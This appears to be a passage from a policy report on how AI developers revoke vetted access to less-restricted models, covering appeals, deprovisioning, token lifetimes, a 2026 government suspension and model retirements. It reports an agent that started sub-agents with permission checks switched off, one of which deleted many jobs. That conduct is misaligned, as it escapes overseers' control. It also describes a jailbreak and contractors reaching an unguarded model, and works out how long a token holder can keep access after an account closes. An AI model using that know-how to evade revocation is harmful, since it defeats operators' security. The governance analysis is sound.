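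These routes are a poor fit for vetted programs. A company whose access Anthropic has narrowed still has an account in good standing, so it has no ban to appeal. Anthropic's help page for the cyber program explains how rejected applicants can reapply, but not what members can do after losing access. The terms members accept when they apply may include a procedure for this.

Figures for all of Anthropic's users give some idea of how often such decisions are wrong. From January to June 2026, the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. About 11% of appeals succeeded. In the same months of 2025, it banned 690,000 accounts and reversed about 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals, a success rate of about 3%. The higher success rate in 2026 could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became better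 at correcting them.

The totals are a poor guide to vetted programs. They include people who signed up from unsupported countries, and many wrongly banned users probably never appeal. Anthropic doesn't list vetted members separately, so it's unclear from the totals how many of them have lost an exemption for misuse, or how many got it back. If a developer removed vetted members on automated flags alone, and the flags were as unreliable as in the example above, about 92% of those members' appeals should succeed, so a success rate of 11% would suggest that the appeals process was bad rather than that the removals were accurate.

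There is a good case for letting developers revoke access at their discretion. An attack can take minutes, so a developer that had to hold a hearing first would often act too late. A detailed explanation could teach a misuser which behavior to avoid next time. Some evidence belongs to other people, such as a victim that doesn't want its break-in made public. No list of violations written in advance will include every new way to abuse a model.

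Errors are hard to correct when a developer revokes access without giving reasons. A tester who doesn't know which request led to the revocation can't produce the contract that would explain that request. Losing access can be serious if it happens while a company is trying to contain a break-in. Honest members may also begin to avoid legitimate work that looks suspicious, which defeats the purpose of the exemption. And if the developer never has to give a reason, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was about security or business.

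Most of the arguments for discretion justify acting before explaining, but they are much weaker as arguments for never explaining. A developer can keep its detection rules secret and still tell a member that the problem was, for example, exploit requests aimed at an unfamiliar network on a certain date. That is enough for an innocent member to know which contract to send as evidence, and it reveals little to a guilty one.

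The US government has made a similar compromise on security clearances, where secrecy matters at least as much. President Bill Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12968 gave people who lost their eligibility a written explanation as detailed as national security allowed, a chance to reply, and an appeal to a high-level panel. Agencies could suspend access while the case continued.

A shorter version would be enough for AI developers, and they could afford it. The developer would give the member a reason within a few days, let the member reply, and have someone who didn't make the first decision review the case. Doing this for 11.4 million banned accounts would be very expensive, but there are far fewer vetted members, and the developer already knows who they are and what work they said they would do. Many cyber cases should also be quick to settle, because the owner of the target can confirm whether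 it authorized the test. Biology cases will often take longer, because a reviewer looking into a suspicious question about a virus usually has no such owner to call.

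## Ending access when people leave or change roles

Most people who should lose an exemption should lose it because they have resigned, finished a contract or moved from the security team to sales, not because they have done anything wrong. The developer rarely hears about these changes because it usually approves an organization and lets that organization choose which employees get access. An employer knows when someone quits, but may have forgotten that the person had access to a less restricted AI model.

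The numbers can be large. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one major life-science company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers that block weapons-related requests. If a tenth of the holders left each year, the company would have to remove about four people every working day. The average number of leavers who still have access equals the departures per year multiplied by the average delay in years:

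| Average delay before removal | Leavers with working access at any time |
|---|---|
| One hour | 0.1 |
| One day | 3 |
| One week | 19 |
| 90 days | 247 |

The 10% rate is only an illustration, and people who change jobs inside the company would add to these totals.

Until November 19, 2025, Anthropic gave large organizations exemptions that covered everyone in them, so a virologist who moved to marketing was still exempt. Since then, it has exempted only individual employees who demonstrably need it, though it still reviews the security of the whole organization. Because each exemption now belongs to a particular person, it can be removed when that person leaves or changes roles.

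### Who has to act

In Anthropic's cyber program, a company's admins can add people without a new application, but each person must meet the tier's security requirements and, in the upper two tiers, belong to the team the company named when it applied. Anthropic words this rule as a limit on adding people, though it's natural to read it as also meaning that an admin should remove a tester who leaves that team for another department. Anthropic's help page sets no deadline for removing anyone and doesn't ask companies to report departures.

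Anthropic would also struggle to spot a departed tester on its own, because the lead's name and the headcount it has on file don't show whether a particular person is still on the team. The seat caps on the two upper tiers help a little, because a team may have to remove someone who has left to free a seat for a new tester.

Many job changes don't affect eligibility for Defense Access, since companies may also give it to developers and others who do some security work. Access is harder to end when Anthropic approved the person as an individual. An independent researcher who changes careers has no administrator to remove the exemption. An employee who applied with a personal account can take the exemption to the next job, and the former employer can't remove it.

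OpenAI puts more of the responsibility into its contract. Its vetting for biology access is meant to keep out people "without a legitimate scientific need", and the person a customer names to oversee access must also handle insider threats. Combining these jobs is sensible because someone who hears that a scientist has resigned after a dispute can immediately check what that scientist can use. But OpenAI sets no deadline for ending access when someone leaves, so the timing depends on the person overseeing access and the customer's own access reviews.

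Under the 24-hour reporting duty, a university has to tell OpenAI if it discovers that a former postdoc has used the model since leaving, because that is unauthorized access. It is less clear whether the duty applies if the account stayed open but nobody used it. If the person who left was the named lead, the duty to report changes to the application also applies.

In academic labs on OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind plan, the principal investigator or lab lead manages access. Students and postdocs join and leave often, and the university's records office may know that a student has graduated long before the lab lead thinks about the student's AI account.

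Anthropic's service for US classified networks avoids much of this problem. As of February 2026, its users could work without the classifiers, but they needed a Secret or Top Secret clearance and access to an accredited, isolated network. Someone who loses access to the network also loses Claude, even if nobody remembers that they used it. Other employers could similarly tie the exemption to something they already take back from everyone who leaves, such as a company laptop or login.

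### Deprovisioning, step by step

Deprovisioning ends a person's access by removing their accounts, roles and keys. Companies usually start with the personnel record, because other systems depend on it. If a tester leaves on Friday and human resources enters the departure on Monday, the automatic steps start three days late. Contractors are easier to miss because they may appear only in a purchasing department's files or a vendor's records. People who change teams are even easier to miss, since they remain on the payroll. Their new manager asks for the permissions they need, but nobody has an urgent reason to ask for the old ones to be removed.

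The next step is to disable the person's account in the identity system, which blocks new logins to every tool that uses the company's single sign-on. Anthropic requires single sign-on for Specialized Access. For Red Team Access it requires accounts on the company's domain, which is weaker, and it lists neither requirement for Defense Access. A leaver with a separate login may therefore still get in after the company disables their main account. Even connected tools don't update instantly. As of 2025, Microsoft documented a cycle of about 40 minutes for copying routine account changes from Entra to other applications.

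An administrator then removes the person from the roles, groups and workspaces that carry the exemption. This is the main way to end access for someone who changes teams, because their login has to stay active. A company on Anthropic's Team plan can't remove the exemption for one person, because it covers every user. The company has to remove the person from the plan or leave the exemption in place.

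OpenAI says a role change in ChatGPT can take up to five minutes to take effect. Administrators also have to check the person's other roles, because any one of them can preserve the access. The API has a separate membership list. If a company manages that list by hand, a scientist it has removed from ChatGPT can remain in the API organization and keep using GPT-Rosalind there.

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for administrators explained that API keys stayed active after a company removed the user who had created them, because the keys belonged to the organization. This keeps a nightly security scan running after its author resigns, but it also lets a former employee who copied the key continue using it. The company should therefore, as a separate step, replace every key the person could see, including those that colleagues created. For Defense Access, the seven-day limit reduces the damage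 if the company forgets to do this, and the ban on API keys from December 15 removes this risk.

Disabling an account prevents new logins, but a browser or coding tool that is already signed in may keep working. Administrators should end those sessions explicitly where the software allows it. OpenAI's five-minute figure applies to role changes, and its GPT-Rosalind help page has no figure for a task that is already running.

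Finally, the company has to deal with AI agents that the person started. An agent can work for hours, and it may run under a service account that belongs to no particular employee. Anthropic's software renews its access tokens automatically. A tester's agent could therefore still be attacking a client's network after the tester leaves, with the client's permission but with nobody reading the results. To prevent this, the company needs a record of who is responsible for each agent, and someone has to take it over or shut it down when that person leaves or changes roles.

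Even a good record can miss agents that other agents have started. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't monitoring the employee's AI use or the sub-agents, and it found out about them only because of the deletion. The employee hadn't left the company, but if they had, checking a list of their known agents would not have revealed the sub-agents.

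### Why a token can outlive an account

A signed access token contains an expiry date. When a program presents the token, the server can check the signature and the date without contacting the identity provider to confirm that the account still exists. This check is fast and works even if the identity provider is briefly unavailable, but a token issued at 11:59 may still work after the company disables the account at noon.

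Anthropic's token exchange, in which a program swaps an identity token from its employer for an access token to Claude, shows how long the gap can be. Let *R* be the time left on the identity token when the company disables the program's account, and *L* the access token's normal lifetime. Because an access token can last at most twice the time left on the identity token, someone who wants the longest possible access should wait until the identity token has *L*/2 left, and exchange it then. The longest access after the account is disabled is:

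longest delay = *R* + *L*/2, if *L* is at most 2*R*

If *L* is longer than that, waiting only shortens the total, so it is best to exchange the identity token immediately, for a total of 2*R*.

| Identity token's remaining life | Access token setting | Longest access after the account closes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 24 hours | Two hours |
| One hour | One hour | 90 minutes |
| One hour | Ten minutes | 65 minutes |
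| Five minutes | One hour | Ten minutes |
| Five minutes | Ten minutes | Ten minutes |

These worst cases assume that the holder hasn't yet exchanged the identity token and that nobody disables the service account on Anthropic's side. If the identity token lasts an hour, cutting the access token's lifetime from one hour to ten minutes ends access only 25 minutes sooner, so a company that wants quick removal also has to shorten the lifetime of its identity tokens.

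Continuous checks can end access quickly without such short token lifetimes. In Microsoft's version, called continuous access evaluation, the identity system notifies participating services when an administrator disables an account or resets its password. The services then reject the person's token even if it hasn't expired. As of 2025, Microsoft warned that this could take up to 15 minutes, whereas its ordinary access tokens last 60 to 90 minutes. It also let tokens in this system last up to 28 hours, because their safety no longer depended mainly on expiry.

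The method works only with services that can receive and act on the notifications. It was also slower for changes in group membership, which Microsoft said could need up to a day to take effect. Someone who moved to another team could therefore keep their old access longer than someone the company had fired.

Fast revocation matters most when a company dismisses someone who may be angry. The company can disable the account during the meeting, and short-lived tokens then leave little time for retaliation. For a planned resignation, it can schedule the removal weeks ahead. If nobody tells the IT department about a departure for three days, it hardly matters whether tokens last ten minutes or 90.

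### What former employees do with leftover access

Evidence about leavers comes from ordinary company systems, since developers don't publish figures on former employees who kept an AI exemption. For *Data Loss Risks During Downsizing* (2009), the Ponemon Institute surveyed 945 American adults who had lost or changed jobs in the previous year and found that 24% still had access to their former employer's computer system or network after leaving. In a 2014 survey of 379 office workers by Osterman Research for the software company Intermedia, 89% still had access to at least one of a former employer's applications, and 49% had logged in to one after leaving.

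The second survey used a looser standard, counting anyone with even one forgotten account in any application. Both sponsors, Symantec and Intermedia, sold products that address the problem, and respondents may have misremembered or misreported what they could use. The surveys are better evidence that leftover access is common than of how common it is. They are also old, and many companies have since automated the removal of access.

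In two prosecuted cases, former employees deleted company data after leaving. Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco in April 2018. Five months later, he got into the company's cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down more than 16,000 customer accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded customers more than $1 million. A New York credit union fired Juliana Barile in May 2021, and an employee asked the credit union's IT contractor to disable Barile's remote access. The contractor didn't do it, and apparently nobody checked. Two days after she was fired, Barile logged in for about 40 minutes and deleted more than 20,000 files.

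A larger set of cases suggests that disabling the leaver's own account isn't always enough. Michelle Keeney and colleagues at the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 49 incidents of insider sabotage from 1996 to 2002 for their *Insider Threat Study* (2005). Former employees or contractors committed 59% of them, and fewer than half of the attackers had authorized access at the time. Many used shared accounts, other people's accounts or secret accounts they had created earlier. The researchers selected only cases of sabotage, so the figures don't show what share of leavers attack, which is surely tiny. But companies still have good reason to check which service accounts and keys a departing administrator has created.

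Theft often happens before the person leaves. For a 2011 report on detecting theft near the end of employment, Michael Hanley and Joji Montelibano, also at Carnegie Mellon, used a database of several hundred insider crimes. They reported that many insiders who stole intellectual property took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Like the sabotage study, this one covers only known crimes, and investigators may examine a person's last month most closely.

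When someone gives notice, withdrawing only the riskier permissions seems better for most people than withdrawing the whole exemption immediately. A tester could finish writing reports with Defense Access, for example, while a colleague takes over the exploit work. Withdrawing the whole exemption would stop some theft, but honest testers would lose weeks of work, and dishonest ones would learn to copy what they want before resigning. If the person has already shown signs of misuse, the company should remove the access at once.

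Removing access immediately prevents new requests, but it can't recover what someone has already copied or learned. US prosecutors alleged that Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than 500 files of confidential AI technology to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Ding resigned in December 2023, and Google suspended Ding's network access within days, more than seven months after the alleged copying ended. Similarly, a former security tester can keep a working exploit, and a biologist can remember how to solve a problem that the model explained.

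### The developers' own staff

Developers have the same problem with their own employees, who often use stronger models than any customer can. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, developers use new models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Some staff also need helpful-only models for their tests.

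In its February report, Anthropic counted "a few hundred" exempt users besides the life-science company and the classified service. Its description of access controls covers manual vetting but not how long a staff member's exemption lasts or what ends it.

That count also missed a far larger group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in the August risk report about contractors who rate Claude's answers for training. From May 2025 to April 2026, their traffic ran without the blocking biology classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted the people with this access, who numbered about 50,000. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the record of what they would have flagged.

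Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. But the February report came out while the gap was still open, and Anthropic has since conceded that the report didn't cover these platforms as a source of risk. Until someone noticed the setting, Anthropic didn't know that the contractors had an exemption, so it couldn't have withdrawn the exemption when a contractor left. The contractors' accounts may still have closed at the end of their assignments, which would have ended the access by accident.

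In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors on the same platforms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biology classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. In the same month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum had reached Mythos Preview with the credentials of someone who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It is unclear whether the two reports describe the same incident. Both show that a developer may depend on a vendor to know who still has access, though neither describes a departed worker.

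Anthropic's published controls are stronger for model weights, which would let a thief run a model without any of the company's safeguards. Two people must approve access to the weights. Privileged cloud accounts must also authenticate again every hour, so a disabled account should stop working within about an hour. ai.rud.is notes that the protections aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and that Anthropic withheld caveats on six of its ten listed controls. An employee who only sends questions to a helpful-only model doesn't need the weights, so the same rules may not apply.

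Monitoring could catch an employee who misuses a model before leaving, but in the period the August report covered, Anthropic checked only a small share of some internal traffic. Its software checked 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal API traffic in which the model used tools. If the software picked requests independently at the 0.2% rate, an employee who made 100 requests would have had about an 18% chance of having at least one checked.

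These rates may be out of date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company expanded its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use and was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Those controls address mistakes by current staff, and would help when someone changes teams only if Anthropic also updates that person's permissions.

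OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published less on this question. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework cover the security of model weights and some risks of internal use. Neither sets an expiry period for employees' access to models without safeguards, or a procedure for people who change teams. Both companies may have detailed internal rules, and any large company has some process for closing the accounts of people who leave. It is less clear what happens when people change teams, because an evaluator who joins the product team keeps the same account.

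The law gives the public little more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts those summaries from public-records requests. In its current safety policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic promises to publish risk reports with some redactions for sensitive details. A developer could publish three figures without helping an attacker much: how many staff can use a helpful-only model, the longest their access can last before someone must approve it again, and how quickly it ends after a transfer or departure.

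Anthropic gave participants in its bioweapons-planning trial two days to use a model without safeguards, the clearest time limit it has published for such access. It presents this as a limit on the exercise and doesn't describe how it closed the accounts afterward.

A departing safety tester also keeps their knowledge of the safeguards, such as which jailbreaks worked and which topics the classifiers handled badly. The developer can make that knowledge much less useful by fixing those weaknesses.

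## Withdrawal for reasons other than the user's conduct

A vetted user can follow every rule, stay in the same job and still lose access. A government may restrict the model, or the developer may redesign its access program, retire the model or tighten its security rules. Proof of good conduct doesn't help in these cases, because misconduct wasn't the reason for the withdrawal.

### The June 2026 order

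On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public. A person close to the company told Freifeld and Shepardson that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. US citizens at vetted American companies also lost access to Mythos 5, although the order didn't cover them. Anthropic's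 other models remained available.

A narrower shutdown of Mythos 5 might have been possible within days. Anthropic knew which organizations had access and could have asked each to certify which employees were still allowed to use the model. But a mistake would have been risky, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Anthropic understood that a jailbreak had prompted the order. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration said Anthropic hadn't responded seriously to Amazon's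 concerns.

The jailbreak could explain the order against Fable 5, since it might have helped a foreign spy agency get past the public safeguards, but it doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, whose vetted users could already do this kind of work without a jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that officials also worried about Chinese access to Mythos, but cited no case of a vetted user passing on access.

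### The experts' objections

Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as defensive work.

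Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter against the order. It had more than 80 signatures on June 14 and nearly 150 two days later. The signers wanted the government to make its AI rules through a democratic process and enforce them transparently, with "appropriate time given to remediate", according to Defense One (2026).

Interviewed by Hendrix (2026) in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos objected mainly that the government had no written standard. When aviation regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows why and what it must fix, but Stamos said Anthropic knew neither. He suggested that officials had either overreacted to something they didn't fully understand or wanted to punish a company they disliked. Stamos works for an AI security startup, so he has an interest in keeping strong models available. Still, Anthropic's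 account supports his complaint about standards, since the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department relied on a power over emerging technologies in the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which it had never used before, according to one expert. Other experts told Freifeld and Shepardson that export rules don't control remote access, which is how customers normally use AI models.

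### Who got access back

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex to a new letter. Their foreign employees could also use it, as could Anthropic's, so security teams did not have to divide their staff by nationality. But Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", so an organization could lose access without breaking any rule.

The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, but it was unclear which ones (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Anthropic described them as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Glasswing had roughly 200 members at the time, some of them outside the US, so many of them probably had to wait longer.

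The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned in stages:

| Users | When access returned | Length of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Listed US organizations using Mythos 5 | From June 26 | At least two weeks |
| Fable 5 users on Anthropic's own platforms | July 1 | 19 days |
| Fable 5 users on outside cloud platforms | "As quickly as possible" after that | Not stated |
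| Other Glasswing members using Mythos 5 | Not stated | Not stated |

On June 30, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on Mythos 5 access for its other American and foreign partners. The end of the export controls therefore didn't automatically restore every vetted user's access. On July 1, Anthropic announced that access to both models was "now restored", but didn't say whether this included all of those partners.

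Fable 5 came back with stricter safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and to notify it quickly of significant jailbreaks.

The harm to users is documented mostly in general terms. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the shutdown cut short companies' work using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defenses (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Gloster also warned that nationality rules could slow patching and split teams that include non-US staff. These harms are plausible, but neither Gloster nor Stamos gave a figure for delayed patches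 or lost working hours.

Stamos thought the damage was limited because Fable 5 was so new that few companies depended on it. Stamos expected that removing the older Opus 4.8 instead would have led to serious outages around the world.

### The government's trusted partners

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced that its new GPT-5.6 Sol would initially go only to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the administration, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

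The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes a "trusted partner" program that gives companies the most advanced models before the public gets them. Membership is in great demand, but outsiders don't know how the administration chooses members. It is also unclear whether the program uses the same list as the June 26 letter.

Unclear criteria make it hard for a company to gain access and to predict when it might lose it. If a power company doesn't know whether it qualified because of its size, its security or its government contracts, it can't tell whether a merger would end its access. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, warned Bloomberg Government that companies would spend their resources competing for political favors.

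The administration may have good reason to keep the names secret, because thieves could use a public list to choose which accounts to steal. But it could still publish the criteria. Anthropic did something like this in October for its own program. It listed factors such as the organization's work, the legal environment in which it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to give up access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. With public criteria, a company could still lose eligibility through no fault of its own, for example if its country passed a law that let the government demand access, but it would be able to anticipate the loss.

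### The October 2026 redesign

On October 6, Anthropic replaced its single level of cyber access with three tiers. Existing members kept their old terms only for the models they already used. The new tiers applied to the newer models, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

The new grant could be narrower than the old one. In September, Anthropic told an approved customer that the old level covered "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases". Penetration testing now requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. A freelance tester approved in September could therefore apparently continue testing with Opus 5, but not with Opus 5.5. A testing firm on the Team plan has the same problem, though it can apply for Red Team Access from an Enterprise or Console account.

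The redesign expanded access for most defenders. A malware analyst in the old cyber program had only Opus and Sonnet models, while even the lowest new tier includes Mythos. People who did offensive work alone or on a cheaper plan may have lost some access.

In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on August 21, Anthropic announced that it would expand the program in the coming weeks and told enrolled users that they didn't need to do anything. This gave the freelance tester more than six weeks' notice of a change, but the announcement didn't mention the important part, the tiers.

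Anthropic's help page no longer includes the promise about existing access. Anthropic may have removed it because the move to the new tiers was complete or because the old terms had ended. Members who still rely on an older model may want to ask which terms apply.

### How a model's retirement ends a grant

Even if the old terms still apply, they can't outlast the models they cover. When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest possible date for each of the four models in the old cyber program:

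| Model | Earliest retirement |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2027 |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2027 |
| Sonnet 5 | June 30, 2027 |
| Opus 5 | July 24, 2027 |

If Anthropic retires the models on the earliest possible dates, the freelance tester's old access will end in July 2027 without anyone deciding to revoke it. Anthropic may keep some of the models longer.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave 60 to 62 days' notice for the six retirements it announced between December 2025 and November 2026. Users of Claude Opus 3 had about six months' notice in 2025.

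Models available only to vetted users may not get even 60 days' notice, because the promise covers public releases. Anthropic marked Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing model, as deprecated on June 9, 2026, meaning it still works but will be retired. As of early December, the retirement date was "to be announced", so a company that had built a scanning system around the model couldn't tell whether it had weeks or months to find a replacement.

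Customers can also miss the announcement. Anthropic emails those who actively use the model through its API, but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's service each set their own retirement schedule, so the same model may become unavailable on different days.

Retirement is a particular problem for research, and Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. A team might be measuring how well an exempt model finds flaws in medical devices when the model is retired halfway through the study. The newer model may be better, but the team can't combine the two sets of results as if they came from one model.

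### When the security rules change

Stricter security rules can stop access while leaving the grant in place. For example, a Defense Access member's software will stop working if it still uses an API key after December 15, 2026. Unlike a retirement, this loss of access ends once the member meets the new requirements.

Anthropic gave members about ten weeks to prepare, and in October it exempted existing access from the new rules. The exemption doesn't cover newer models, so a small nonprofit could either keep its old keys and old models for a while or set up the stronger login and token system to use the new ones.

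Withdrawing access to guard against stolen keys is easier to justify than a surprise shutdown, because stolen keys are a real danger and users can see what they have to fix.

### Notice, a fallback and time to finish

Advance notice is reasonable when a developer retires a model or redesigns a program, because neither is an emergency. The developer should tell each holder which models and kinds of work will stop, and when, rather than just announcing improvements in general terms. Sixty days may be enough to change a scanning script, but researchers planning a year-long study need to know the retirement date before they begin.

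Advance warning is harder to justify for security orders, because it also gives a spy or thief time to act before losing access. If officials have evidence that someone is diverting a model, they should be able to stop that user immediately. The evidence Anthropic described in June was much weaker, and giving vetted defenders a few days' warning would probably have added little risk. But the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

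A fallback model helps only if the user has permission to do the same work with it. In June, Glasswing members who still had access to Mythos Preview could presumably return to it, since the order didn't cover that model. Members who also belonged to the separate cyber program could use Opus 4.8 with fewer blocks. Anyone else who switched to Opus 4.8 got the public safeguards, which could block the task they were trying to finish. Developers could avoid this by approving each vetted user for a second, older model in advance.

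Users also have to test the fallback. Stamos told Hendrix that most companies can't switch models automatically, and that those that can often haven't adjusted their prompts or checked the results. A second American supplier protects against one company's decisions but not against the government, which restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June. Stamos also pointed to an idea raised by the security engineer Niels Provos, keeping an open-weight model in reserve. A company can run it on its own computers, so no developer can switch it off. But the model may be less capable, and the company is then responsible for preventing misuse.

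Work in progress needs separate protection. A tester who loses the model halfway through a job may have found a flaw in a hospital's system but not yet confirmed it or written the fix. The developer could refuse new projects but let existing ones run for another two weeks, and keep old conversations readable for longer. Users can reduce the damage by saving their findings outside the developer's systems as they go.

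Under an order like the one in June, a developer can't offer this extra time unless the government allows it. The Commerce Department has allowed extra time before. In May 2019, days after restricting exports to the Chinese company Huawei, it issued a 90-day license that let existing networks and phones keep receiving support. A similar license for vetted Mythos 5 users could have let hospitals and power companies finish their repairs while officials examined the jailbreak.

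## Standing grants compared with task-bound grants

The harm from withdrawing access late, or from forgetting to remove someone who has left, depends on how much access that person had. A standing grant covers all work of a given kind until it expires or someone withdraws it. A task-bound grant covers one named project or task and ends with it. Anthropic's cyber tiers and OpenAI's Daybreak are standing grants, while the six-month biology grants that the press described in September cover single projects. Standing grants leave more unused access for someone to steal or abuse, but task-bound grants make researchers wait more often.

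### Temporary privilege on request

Companies face the same choice with administrator accounts, whose holders can read or delete almost anything. In 1975, the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every user and program should have only the powers its job requires. Many companies now apply the principle to time as well, and switch on an administrator's powers only on request. Security engineers call this just-in-time access. It usually works like this:

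1. The company lists the people who may request a powerful role. Being on the list gives nobody any power by itself.
2. An engineer who needs the role requests it, gives a reason and a duration, and proves their identity again.
3. Software approves routine requests at once. For the most sensitive roles, a colleague has to approve.
4. The role switches off when the time runs out, and the system logs the request and the approval.

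As of 2025, Microsoft's version let companies cap each period of access at anything up to 24 hours.

These systems need an emergency route because servers may fail while the approver is asleep. Engineers call it "break glass", after fire alarms kept behind glass. It grants access immediately, but it also sends an alert, and someone checks afterward what the user did.

The few measured results come from ordinary computer systems. A 2023 Microsoft report on cloud permissions found that accounts used about 1% of the permissions they held, which suggests that most standing access goes unused. However, Microsoft sells tools for trimming permissions, and an unused permission isn't necessarily dangerous. Google's engineers estimated that they could have prevented about 13% of the outages they reviewed, or made them less severe, if staff had changed live systems only through automated or checked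 tools, with an audited emergency route. They made this estimate after the fact, and it concerned accidents more than attacks.

Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) examined a month of access logs from Norwegian hospitals where staff could open records outside their normal permissions by giving a reason. About 43% of some 12,000 users did so, and they opened the records of more than half of roughly 99,000 patients this way. Nobody could realistically check so many exceptions for misuse. People could also come to use an emergency route to an AI model routinely if the ordinary route were too slow for daily work.

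A company with a standing grant can already run its own just-in-time system. In the Claude Console, an administrator can add a tester to the exempt workspace on the morning of a test and remove them that evening. Each change takes minutes because Anthropic doesn't review it. This system protects an honest company from stolen accounts and careless staff, but it doesn't protect the developer from a dishonest company.

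### Forty people for a year, or twelve for six weeks

If a company gives 40 security researchers access all year, there are 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 person-hours during which someone could misuse or steal that access. Suppose only three projects need it, each with four different people for six weeks. Grants limited to those projects would create 3 × 4 × 1,008 = 12,096 person-hours of exposure, about 3.5% as many.

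Suppose also that each project has ten tasks, and that every approval takes ten working days. One standing approval then costs ten days of waiting, while separate approvals for 30 tasks cost 300:

| Design | Approvals a year | Exposure in person-hours | Working days of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing grant for all 40 people | 1 | 350,400 | 10 |
| Standing grant for the 12 who need it | 1 | 105,120 | 10 |
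| One grant for each project | 3 | 12,096 | 30 |
| One grant for each task | 30 | 12,096 or less | 300 |

The company can remove 70% of the exposure without extra waiting by leaving out the 28 people who don't need access. Moving from the original standing grant to project grants removes over 96% of the exposure but adds 20 days of waiting.

Splitting the projects into tasks reduces exposure much less. If the tasks fill the six weeks and involve the whole team, exposure doesn't fall at all. Even if each task needs only one of the four people, exposure falls by another 9,072 person-hours and waiting increases by 270 days. That is a reduction of about 34 person-hours per extra day of waiting, compared with roughly 16,900 for the change from the original standing grant to project grants.

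People can sometimes do other work while they wait, so the time lost depends mainly on whether they can plan ahead. A team that knows all ten tasks at the start can submit the requests together and wait ten days once. If each task depends on the result of the previous one, the team waits ten days before each one, and a six-week project takes 26 weeks.

If each approval took only about two hours and 40 minutes of an eight-hour working day, 30 approvals would involve no more total waiting than the single standing approval. Software can approve routine requests that quickly, but a committee probably can't.

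### Why exposure isn't risk

The 3.5% figure is a reasonable guide for threats that arrive at random times, such as a thief who finds an old password, because the access will usually be switched off. It doesn't mean that project grants remove 96.5% of the risk.

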